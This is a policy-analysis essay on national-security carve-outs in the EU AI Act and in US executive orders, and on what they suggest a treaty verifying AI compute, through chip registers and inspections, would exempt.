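# National-security exemptions in domestic AI laws and what they suggest an AI treaty would exempt

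## What an exemption clause does and what a compute treaty would ask

A national-security exemption, or carve-out, excludes military, intelligence or defence work from a law that would otherwise cover it. It is usually part of the scope clause, the article that sets out what a law or treaty covers. Such exemptions are common in AI laws. In *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense*, written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Cheverton (2025) compared AI rules in the United States, China, the European Union, Britain and Singapore and found that the most wide-ranging frameworks exclude military and related uses.

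No treaty yet requires a state to open its AI computing power to inspection by other states, though researchers have drafted some that would. The two leading AI powers, China and the United States, have started to talk. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that after a summit in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Talks are a long way from inspections, but anyone trying to predict or draft a treaty that might follow has to consider whether a government that exempts its military and intelligence services from its own AI law will insist on the same exemption in the treaty.

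A country that exempts national security from its domestic AI law would probably want a similar exemption in a treaty, because a ministry that keeps its own country's regulator out of its data centres is unlikely to welcome a foreign one. But a treaty would let the ministry see its rival's machines in return for access to its own, whereas a domestic law gives it nothing in return. Which consideration matters more depends partly on what the domestic clause exempts, and clauses that look alike can differ a great deal.

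### Why compute is the usual object

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train these models by having computers process a vast body of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Engineers measure the amount of computation this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Compute means the computing power used to train or run models, whether counted in chips or in operations.

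Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips because it involves so much computation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that xAI used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train its model Grok 4. Nvidia's H100, the chip usually used for comparison, has a rated speed of 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. At half that speed, a reasonable figure for real work, one H100 would need about 32,000 years to train Grok 4. Epoch AI also estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Finishing within nine months would take around 43,000 H100s working together, and finishing within three months would take nearly 130,000. Sites on this scale exist, including the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, which has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion.

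Installations of that size are hard to hide, unlike an algorithm, which fits on a memory stick. This is a large part of their appeal to treaty drafters. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares compute to uranium and names four features that distinguish it from AI's other inputs, data and algorithms: outsiders can detect it, its owner can deny it to others, anyone can count it, and very few firms make it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists the same four features and adds that frontier AI requires compute. It also reports that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

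*The LLM Mirage* (2026) disputes that compute is the right thing to regulate. It argues that a model becomes a weapon when people develop, modify or deploy it for military effect, not because of its architecture or training compute. On this view, rules should depend on intended use and foreseeable effects, as the law of armed conflict does, and a rule about chips will miss some real weapons while burdening harmless software. This is a persuasive account of what makes AI dangerous in war, but it is less helpful to a state that has to check on a rival, because inspectors can count chips but have no comparable way to check intentions.

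Any compute threshold in a treaty would also need regular revision, because compute becomes a less accurate proxy for a model's abilities over time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would rather limit what models can do, but concede that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. They cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall about threefold each year. Hardware is changing as well. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

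### What a treaty would ask of a government

In this literature, a compute treaty is a proposed international agreement under which states would declare large chip clusters or training runs and let others check them. This checking is called verification, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules.

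The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most complete compute treaty available. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, so the terms are severe. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a threshold that many existing models already exceed. A milder treaty could keep the underlying mechanisms without the ban.

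The treaty would first require each government to hand over, within 120 days, a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, interconnections and, where available, serial numbers. The government would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

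A compute treaty would also require inspectors or devices. The draft lists resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips themselves, and re-runs of declared jobs to see whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspection could start at once, while remote methods need better security first. In one remote method, a chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the delays in its replies show roughly where it is. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows another check from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare nuclear plants with their design documents. In a data centre, the same comparison could expose a hidden room of undeclared machines.

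Governments would also report training runs in advance. In the MIRI draft, this duty covers runs of 10²² FLOP or more, which 16 H100s could reach in about a week, and the report includes the code, the data and an estimate of the total operations. Under the lighter scheme the UN board describes, a developer notifies its own government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the computing confirms the notice before granting access. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sketches a path on which the United States and China first tell each other about major runs, so even MIRI does not expect states to begin with the full scheme.

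Researchers disagree somewhat about how much of this would work today. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, but expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI inside weapons. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, are more cautious, stressing that the mechanisms vary in maturity. If Harack and colleagues are right, the argument over exemptions will concern military data centres much more than drones or missiles.

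The MIRI draft covers those data centres under a purpose-blind rule, which applies to all compute above a set size, civilian or military. Scher and colleagues grant that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but they offer such sites more automated checks and fewer visits by foreigners, not an exemption. The draft singles out only civilian purposes for leniency, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on tamper-resistant devices that report what chips have done, goes further and suggests that checks on government and military data centres could matter even more than checks on commercial ones.

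Defence ministries' main reasons to resist, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), are that a declared location, an inspector's visit or a monitoring feature on a chip could each expose sensitive data and software to spies and saboteurs. The paper considers these worries manageable with preparation, and notes that nearly all states have disclosed the sites of their nuclear energy facilities to the IAEA. A cluster that an intelligence agency uses to break codes is a harder case than a power station, however.

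### Five questions to put to a clause

The clauses in force, from the European Union's exclusion to American executive orders and chip rules, vary in wording. These questions group the clauses by what they would mean for a treaty. The clauses in italics are invented.

1. What triggers the exemption? Under a purpose test, it depends on what people use a system for, whoever owns it: *This Act does not apply to AI systems used for defence.* Replace "used for defence" with "owned or operated by the Ministry of Defence" and the clause becomes an owner test, which ignores use. Other clauses turn on the type of system (autonomous weapons, say) or on the secrecy of information, so that a duty lapses only where compliance would reveal something classified.

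2. Who decides that it applies? A court or regulator may have the last word, or the government may keep it: *This Act does not apply where the Minister considers that national security so requires.* In a treaty, the equivalent is a self-judging clause, one whose application is decided by the state that invokes it. The wording of such a clause puts no ceiling on the compute it can remove, and the other parties can do little except complain or leave.

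3. Does it remove every duty, or only some? *The Ministry shall register its AI systems, but the register shall not be public.* This clause takes away publication and leaves registration standing. A government that accepts it at home has accepted that somebody outside the project may hold a list, and a confidential declaration to a treaty body is closer to that than to full secrecy.

4. Does another oversight regime take over? *The Inspector-General of Defence shall apply equivalent safety rules to exempt systems.* Cheverton found that in the United States separate federal rules cover defence and national security, with different frameworks for different agencies. An exemption of this kind shows a government that objects to the civilian overseer and accepts rules as such. Whether it would accept a foreign overseer is another matter, but at least records would exist for someone to check.

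5. Does it touch duties to report compute, or only duties about uses? *The ban on emotion recognition at work does not apply to the armed forces.* A government could adopt that sentence and still declare every chip it owns.

The last question eliminates more clauses than one might expect, because domestic AI law contains few rules about compute or even about models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. Prohibitions in those jurisdictions address how a system is used nearly four times as often as what it can do. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Where there is no duty to report compute, the armed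 forces have never needed an exemption from one, so the lack of an exemption is no more informative about what a compute treaty would exempt than an exemption in a law about emotion recognition would be.

### One cluster under two tests

Suppose a company owns a cluster of 20,000 H100s. From January to June it leases the cluster to a defence ministry, which trains a classified model. From July to December it rents the same chips to hospitals and software firms. In the second row of the table, the ministry owns the cluster instead.

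| Arrangement | Purpose test ("used for defence") | Owner test ("owned by the ministry") | Purpose-blind rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company owns the cluster, ministry leases it for half the year | Exempt for six months | Never exempt | Covered all year |
| Ministry owns the cluster, company leases it for half the year | Exempt for six months | Exempt all year | Covered all year |

Under the purpose test, the exemption applies while the chips do the ministry's work. It hides how the chips are used more than where they are, because an inspector who counts them in July can guess what was there in March. At half their rated speed, the 20,000 chips would perform about 1.6×10²⁶ FLOP in the six exempt months, over 150 times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. Leaving that much computation unexplained would defeat a method that Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, in which the operator logs what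 its chips have done, lets inspectors check the log, and then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. This cluster could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, so for a treaty with that ceiling, a two-day exemption would do nearly as much damage as a six-month one.

The owner test gives the opposite result. Because the company owns the chips, every duty applies all year, including to the ministry's classified training run. The ministry would surely object, and it could avoid the duties by buying the building. If the clause reads "owned or operated", the ministry could instead lease the building and have its own staff run the machines, which would restore the exemption for January to June.

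Split arrangements like this one are normal in the industry. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud partners own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. If agencies rent from the same companies, a treaty with an owner test that exempts only state property would still cover the chips they rent. A purpose test would exempt whatever share of those chips the agencies were using, and outsiders would struggle to check that share.

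A purpose test is also hard to apply when a model's purpose changes after training. Cheverton calls the boundaries of carve-outs porous at best, because the technology is inherently dual-use. In the invented cluster, the company might train a general model for its hospital customers in the autumn, and the ministry might adapt it for targeting in the spring. The adaptation is defence work, but the autumn run, which used most of the compute, was civilian when it took place. The two sides to a treaty could argue for a long time about whether that run still counted as civilian.

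## The European Union's exclusion

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring, places heavy duties on high-risk systems, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Its scope clause, Article 2, contains the best-known purpose test in AI law, which excludes military, defence and national-security uses. It is unclear how far that exclusion extends to the rules on general-purpose models, which are the only rules in the Act that depend on compute.

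### The wording

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces alongside the recitals (the explanatory notes at the front of an EU law), has three sentences. Under the first, the Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law and does not affect member states' legal powers over national security. The second excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as people market, deploy or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", "with or without modification" and "regardless of the type of entity" that carries out the work. The third excludes systems that nobody has marketed or put into service in the EU, if people there use the output exclusively for those purposes. A European defence ministry that buys image analysis from a firm running its models in America would rely on this third sentence.

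The word "exclusively" restricts sellers more than users. Under Recital 24, if a company markets a system for defence and also for policing or civilian work, the system stays within the Act and the company must make it comply. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) give the example of a firm that offers remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, for both law enforcement and national security. The firm has to comply, but an intelligence agency that uses the same product to gather intelligence does not, because Recital 24 also excludes from the Act any defence use of a system marketed for civilian purposes. A ministry therefore only has to show that its own use is for defence, even if the product has other customers.

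The exclusion applies to systems used "with or without modification", so a regulator cannot argue that a commercial product an army uses unchanged is still a commercial product and should be regulated as one. The exclusion covers an army's use of a chatbot whether the army takes it off the shelf or retrains it on classified documents.

The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" makes the clause a purpose test. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reads it to mean that the exclusion depends on purposes or uses and extends to private operators to whom a state entrusts the work. On the same reading, a public body can fall outside the exclusion. A military unit that lends its face-recognition software to the police for a murder inquiry is doing law enforcement, so the software is not exempt. The Commission also says the Act covers Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies.

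An exempt military system comes back under the Act if someone uses it for civilian, humanitarian, policing or public-security ends, even temporarily, and that user must then ensure that it complies. The rule is strict, but enforcing it depends on somebody noticing the new use. Besliu (2026) reports in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* that no EU institution has authority to track what happens to AI systems financed by the European Defence Fund once the projects end. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi told Besliu that a check at the point of civilian use comes too late, since regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers trained the model. Treaty inspectors would have similar trouble with a training run that took place under an exemption, because they would depend on whatever logs the operator had kept.

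Much of the legal criticism concerns the boundary between national security, which the Act excludes, and public security, which it covers. The EU's Court of Justice defines both in terms of threats to the basic functions and interests of society, and distinguishes them by how serious and specific the threat is. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) points out that a developer can hardly know this when putting a product on sale. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a position paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, argues that developers will not build separate systems for investigating a drug gang and a bomb threat. It cites the Pegasus spyware, nominally a national-security product, which police forces allegedly also used. For compute, this boundary probably matters less than the one between defence and commerce, because few police tools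 need their own frontier training run.

### How national security came into the text

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 excluded only military systems. The table gives the sentence on AI systems at four stages.

| Stage | Purposes for which the sentence excludes AI systems | Activities it names |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Exclusively military | Developed or used |
| Compromise text of the Slovenian presidency, 2021 | Exclusively military or national security | Developed or used |
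| Council's text in the final talks, December 2023 | Exclusively military or defence | Placed on the market, put into service or used |
| Adopted Act, June 2024 | Exclusively military, defence or national security | Placed on the market, put into service or used |

The Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, added the national-security exclusion. Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency in late 2021, justified the addition by saying that national security is the sole responsibility of the member states, according to ECNL. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a presidency note, records that the Council adopted its negotiating position unanimously in December 2022.

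The December 2023 row is somewhat puzzling. Henning's *The Member States' Wish List* reproduces the text that the Council put forward in the closing talks with the Parliament and the Commission, which mentions national security only in the sentence on the member states' competences. According to the summary in eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act*, the deal announced on 9 December had the same division. The adopted Act also mentions national security in the sentence on AI systems, so the words must have returned there during the technical drafting that followed the deal. The change helps private contractors in particular. A firm working for an intelligence service can now point to the purpose of the system instead of having to argue that its work falls within a member state's competence, a concept that the Court of Justice reads narrowly.

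The drafters also dropped the word "developed", so the exclusion now follows the Act's general pattern of regulating products once they reach a market or a user. Training is development, so this change matters more for compute than the argument over national security does.

*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) provides the best evidence on who pushed for the exclusion, drawing on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. According to minutes from 18 November 2022, France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". At a later meeting, Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position. A source in the European Parliament called the fight one of the toughest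 of the negotiation and said that the Parliament lost it. In an interview for Tech Policy Press' *Europe Advances its AI Act*, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi said that countries like France repeatedly demand this exemption in EU legislation. Vogiatzoglou notes that the governments had put almost the same wording into a draft regulation on electronic privacy in 2021.

These minutes are strong evidence that France defended the clause but weaker evidence that France originated it, since "maintained" refers to wording that Slovenia had circulated a year earlier. According to Maggiore and colleagues, the dispute was about surveillance in public places and which authorities could carry it out. Nobody in the published extracts mentions data centres or training runs. A negotiator can infer that France and at least eight other governments will use political capital to keep their security services exempt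 from outside rules, but the record does not show how they would react to a request for a list of chips.

### Article 4(2) and the Court of Justice

The exclusion is based on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, one of the EU's two founding treaties, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of the member states. Recital 24 cites the article for all the excluded purposes. It also justifies the national security exclusion by the operational needs of the work and the national rules that already apply. It justifies the military and defence exclusion on the further ground that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for regulating AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities.

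Article 4(2) divides powers between the EU and its member states, so it is not an argument against a compute treaty. A state that signs a treaty opening its military clusters to inspectors is exercising its responsibility for national security. A defence ministry that cited Article 4(2) against a treaty its own government had negotiated would be misusing it, though governments may have other reasons to refuse. The remark about international law, if anything, supports regulation by treaty. Article 4(2) would cause more difficulty if the EU tried to join a compute treaty on its members' behalf. The EU could hardly promise access to a French or Polish intelligence cluster, so each member state would have to sign for itself.

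The Court of Justice has read the national-security exception more narrowly than the governments would like. *La Quadrature du Net*, decided in October 2020, concerned telecommunications companies that retained customer data on national-security grounds. The Court held that EU law does not cease to apply merely because a state acts to protect national security, and it confined the exception to purely governmental activity. EU law does not apply when an intelligence service intercepts communications with its own equipment, but the Court can review a state's order that a telecoms company keep its customers' records, because the order imposes a duty on a private business in a field that EU law governs.

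Vogiatzoglou, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, says that Article 2(3) arguably conflicts with this ruling. The Court distinguished between the state acting alone and the state acting through private companies, but Article 2(3) removes that distinction by applying the exclusion "regardless of the type of entity" involved. Vogiatzoglou treats the Court's case law as part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above regulations such as the AI Act. On that view, a future judgment could bring private contractors back within the Act despite Article 2(3).

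The best reply is that in *La Quadrature du Net* the Court had to decide whether national security let France and other states escape existing EU rules on electronic communications, whereas in the AI Act the EU's legislators decided how far a new law should go. Article 4(2) limits what the EU may regulate, but it does not oblige the EU to regulate everything up to that limit. The legislators could have passed no AI law at all, so they were presumably free to pass one that leaves out defence contractors.

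The reply seems to have the stronger argument on the clause's validity, but Vogiatzoglou has the better argument about how the Court would interpret it. Recital 24 justifies the exclusion partly by Article 4(2), and if that provision protects only purely governmental activity, it cannot justify exempting a company. The Court has also long construed security exceptions strictly, so it would probably examine closely a firm's claim that its system serves "exclusively" national security. However the clause is read, data-protection law still applies when an agency works with personal data that private companies collected.

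No court has ruled on the exclusion in Article 2(3). Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that a year after the Act's bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement of them. Until a case arises, national regulators and the Commission apply the exclusion. Article 2(3) is not a self-judging clause, because nothing in it makes a government's opinion decisive. Maggiore and colleagues therefore go further than the text when they describe the exclusion as available whenever a state deems it necessary. Vogiatzoglou nonetheless expects some governments to stretch it and others to apply it narrowly.

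For compute, the disagreement is about how to treat contractors. If the Court extended *La Quadrature du Net* to the AI Act, the EU's purpose test would become close to an owner test. A ministry's own cluster would stay outside the Act, but a contractor's defence work would fall under it. This would affect ministries that rent their computing power much more than those that build their own data centres.

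### Who must report a model above 10²⁵ FLOP

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider (the company or body that develops the model and puts it on the market) must then notify the Commission's AI Office without delay, as EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* explains. Article 52 requires this notice within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider also has further duties, including risk assessment and cybersecurity.

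The hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s in the previous section would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about twelve days, and Grok 4 used around fifty times that much compute. The threshold is ten times the level above which the MIRI draft would ban training. The provider's notice has to show that the model meets the threshold, but the Act does not require a register of clusters or chips. A government could therefore accept this duty for every model it trained without telling anyone where its data centres are.

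The exclusion's main sentence refers only to "AI systems". In the Act, a model is the trained network and a system is the product built around it. Two other exclusions in Article 2, for scientific research and for development before release, each cover "AI systems or AI models". Read literally, then, the exclusion for defence does not cover models. This omission may be an accident of timing. The exclusion dates from 2021, while large language models were late additions to the negotiations, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Deal on the EU's AI Act*, and the drafters may never have updated the older clause. The sentence on competences applies to the whole Act, including the rules on models, but it protects only the member states' powers over national security and does not mention defence.

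Three cases show what difference this makes. Each involves a general-purpose model that takes 3×10²⁵ FLOP to train, or about five weeks on the hypothetical cluster.

#### A ministry trains a model for its own use

The ministry does not have to submit a notification, mainly because it does not supply its model to anyone else. The Act covers providers that place general-purpose models on the market, which means supplying them for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. The ministry would therefore fall outside these rules even without the national-security exclusion.

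Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, unless the use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines treat in-house use as putting a system into service, and they accept that a public authority can be a provider. A tax authority that trained a large model and used it to decide whom to audit might therefore have to notify. The defence ministry does not, because its system serves only defence and is excluded from the Act, so putting that system into service does not count as placing the model on the market.

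A company that trained a model of this size and never released it or built a product on it would be in much the same position. The Act does not cover research and development before release, which the European Commission attributes to the Act's "market-based logic". The fact that EU governments do not report their own military models under the Act is therefore poor evidence that they would refuse to report them under a treaty.

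#### A company trains a model under a defence contract

Here the company trains the model on its own cluster and delivers it to the ministry for a fee. That is a supply for use in the course of a commercial activity, so on a literal reading the company has placed a general-purpose model on the market and must notify the AI Office. The exclusion for AI systems does not apply, because the company delivered a model.

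The company can reasonably answer that the sentence on competences protects the member states' national-security powers "regardless of the type of entity" to which they entrust the work, and that a duty to notify the Commission of a classified model arguably interferes with those powers. It would also be strange for the Act to exclude a weapons-planning system but require notification of the model inside it. The company's position is stronger if it delivers a finished system instead of a bare model, since it can argue that supplying an excluded system does not place the model inside it on the market. And a model trained for one narrow task, such as recognising ships, would fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model however much compute its training used.

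The text suggests that notification is required, and *La Quadrature du Net* supports that reading, because the duty falls on a private company in a field that EU law governs. In practice, though, it is hard to imagine the AI Office fining a defence contractor for keeping its client's secret. A treaty that borrowed the EU's wording would have the same uncertainty in the case where it matters most, a large private cluster doing classified work.

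#### A company sells one model to both markets

The civilian sales place the model on the market, so the company must notify the AI Office even if it signs a defence contract before or afterwards. The ministry's own use remains outside the Act. The AI Office learns that the model exists and that its training crossed the threshold, but not how the ministry uses it.

Cheverton warns that rules on general-purpose models can affect what is available to armed forces even where military uses are exempt, and that a register of the commercial models used in defence tools could help a hostile state that gained access to it. A supplier could avoid the problem by training a separate model only for defence. Vogiatzoglou doubts that this would be worthwhile, since security agencies may lack the money and capacity to develop such systems without industry, and a developer serving both markets would have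 to maintain one system that complies with the Act and another that does not. If that is right, the AI Office will already know about many of the largest models in European military use, and most of the compute used to build them will have gone into training runs that the exclusion did not cover.

### What later guidelines and the 2026 amendments changed

The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 confirmed the purpose test but dealt with the Act's banned practices, not with models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) followed in July. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) lists their four core topics: what counts as a general-purpose model, when a provider places one on the market, the exemptions for open-source models, and enforcement. Defence is not on the list, although the defence contractor's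 position depends on the first two topics.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It rewrote two paragraphs of Article 2 and added another, on products that other safety laws already cover. It did not change Article 2(3), the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold or the duty to notify. The amendment was an obvious opportunity to add "or AI models" to the exclusion, but legislators may have left the words out only because nobody raised the point.

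The Omnibus did change who may enter a company's buildings. Where one company or group develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office now supervises the system and may conduct on-site inspections. Its officials can enter any business premises the company has in the EU, examine and copy data relevant to their task, question staff and seal rooms. They need a judge's authorisation where national law requires one, and they can call on the police if the company obstructs them. National regulators still supervise some systems, including certain systems that police and border authorities provide. If an investigation involves a public authority's data or AI system, the national regulator has to assist.

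In the Omnibus, European governments agreed to let officials from outside their own administrations inspect private AI companies on their territory, but left the defence exclusion unchanged. The new powers cover AI systems, so the AI Office could not use them to audit a computing cluster except to examine the AI systems running on it. Its inspectors could still enter a building where a company serves hospitals from some racks and a defence ministry from others. The exclusion bars them from inspecting the ministry's systems, but the Omnibus sets out no procedure for determining which racks run those systems.

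## United States executive orders and memoranda

The United States has no general AI statute like the EU's AI Act, so Congress has no scope clause in which to exempt the armed forces. Presidents have regulated AI mainly through executive orders and national security memoranda, which instruct federal agencies and can be revoked by a president signing a new one. These documents treat national-security AI separately. Civilian agencies follow published guidance, while the armed forces and intelligence agencies follow rules that the executive branch writes, supervises and partly classifies. Companies give the government information, either voluntarily or under reporting requirements.

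### The reporting duties of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, came closer than any other American measure to the declarations a compute treaty would require. It created two duties under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

The first duty required companies that were developing a powerful general-purpose model, or intended to, to tell the government about their training plans, the security of the finished model and the results of their safety tests. Until the Commerce Department chose a definition, this duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. The second duty required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total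 computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second in a single data centre, which is about 100,000 H100 chips at their rated speed. The MIRI draft would register clusters starting at 16 H100s.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reporting duties quarterly. "Covered U.S. persons" would have had to report training runs and clusters above the thresholds, including any they planned for the next six months. The term included citizens, residents and entities organised under American law.

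Neither text named federal agencies. The order's duty on models applied to "companies", which leaves out an agency that trains its own. Its duty on clusters applied to companies, individuals "or other organizations or entities", words that could include a government laboratory if read alone. They probably did not, because the Defense Production Act is a means of getting information from industry, and a president can simply ask an agency what computers it owns. It is less clear whether the duties covered contractors. Private companies and universities run most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, including the ones that design nuclear weapons, and these contractors are entities organised under American law.

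The owner of the hypothetical cluster of 20,000 H100s would have had nothing to report, because the cluster has about a fifth of the computing power that triggered the hardware duty. If the Defense Department had leased the cluster, it could have trained a model past 10²⁶ operations in about four months. The duty on models would not have applied, because the developer would not have been a company.

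The omission of government agencies from the order's reporting scheme is little evidence of how Washington would respond to a treaty. The drafters wanted to inform the government about industry, so they were not deciding whether to keep agencies secret. Still, the order shows that an American administration thought it reasonable to make the owner of a large cluster disclose its location and computing power. Washington could hardly argue later that such a declaration is unworkable, only that it did not want to make one to foreigners.

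President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Commerce Department never finalized its proposed rule. The orders and memoranda of June 2026 do not revive the duty to report clusters.

### What counts as a national security system

The separate track depends on a category in federal information-security law, the national security system. The category covers certain information systems that an agency, or a contractor or other organisation acting on its behalf, uses or operates. Such a system qualifies if procedures for classified information protect it at all times. It also qualifies if its function involves intelligence, cryptology related to national security, command and control of military forces, equipment that is integral to a weapon, or something else critical to a military or intelligence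 mission, though this last group excludes routine administrative systems such as payroll and logistics.

This definition combines tests that the EU's clause keeps separate. A system must meet an owner test, which is broad enough to include contractors, and also either a purpose test or a secrecy test. A company's cluster therefore becomes part of a national security system while the company runs it for an intelligence agency. A general-purpose model that the company trained for the open market does not qualify merely because an agency later buys access to it, though the system in which the agency installs the model may.

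In practice, each agency identifies its own national security systems under federal guidelines, and there is some disagreement about the results. The White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), a presidential memorandum known as NSPM-12, sets up a working group to settle which civilian agencies' systems qualify. It also uses a wider definition than the one above, adding other systems run by or for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies if a breach would have a debilitating effect on their missions. A treaty that exempted "national security systems" as American law defines them would therefore let the United States enlarge the exemption by amending its own law or classifying more of its work.

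The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) excludes AI from its guidance on agency use when the AI is a component of a national security system. For other AI that it classes as "high-impact", the current guidance, memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, requires agencies to test the AI before they use it, assess its effects, monitor it and keep a person responsible for it. The exclusion depends on the system rather than the agency, so the Defense Department has to follow the guidance when it uses AI for ordinary office work. M-25-21 regulates how agencies use AI and does not require reports of training runs or computing clusters.

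The Biden administration had intended the excluded systems to have their own rules. Executive Order 14110 called for a separate memorandum on military and intelligence AI, and National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) followed in October 2024. According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American civil-liberties group, the framework published with NSM-25 prohibited certain uses, identified high-impact uses that needed more scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. NSM-25 thus paired the exemption with substitute rules, and the agencies it covered accepted public rules about what they might do with AI but did not accept outside inspectors.

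### The order of June 2026 on frontier models

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), sets the current rules for companies. It replaces a compute threshold with a test of ability. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified benchmarks to decide when a model's skill at hacking makes it a "covered frontier model".

Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies. They may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that the relevant section does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

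Officials had 60 days to design the framework. They finished it in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what it left unclear, including which models it covers. Federal agencies now face a lawsuit amid complaints about the secrecy, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026).

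Sources disagree about how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, treats it as voluntary, as the text says, and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that they cannot really decline. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but OpenAI's own statement is hard to explain if companies feel free to refuse.

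Under either reading, information moves only from AI developers to the NSA. According to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the agency's deputy director wants access to "all" models, but the order has no provision for the NSA to show its own models to anyone. The order addresses "AI developers" throughout and treats national security systems separately, as networks to defend against attack.

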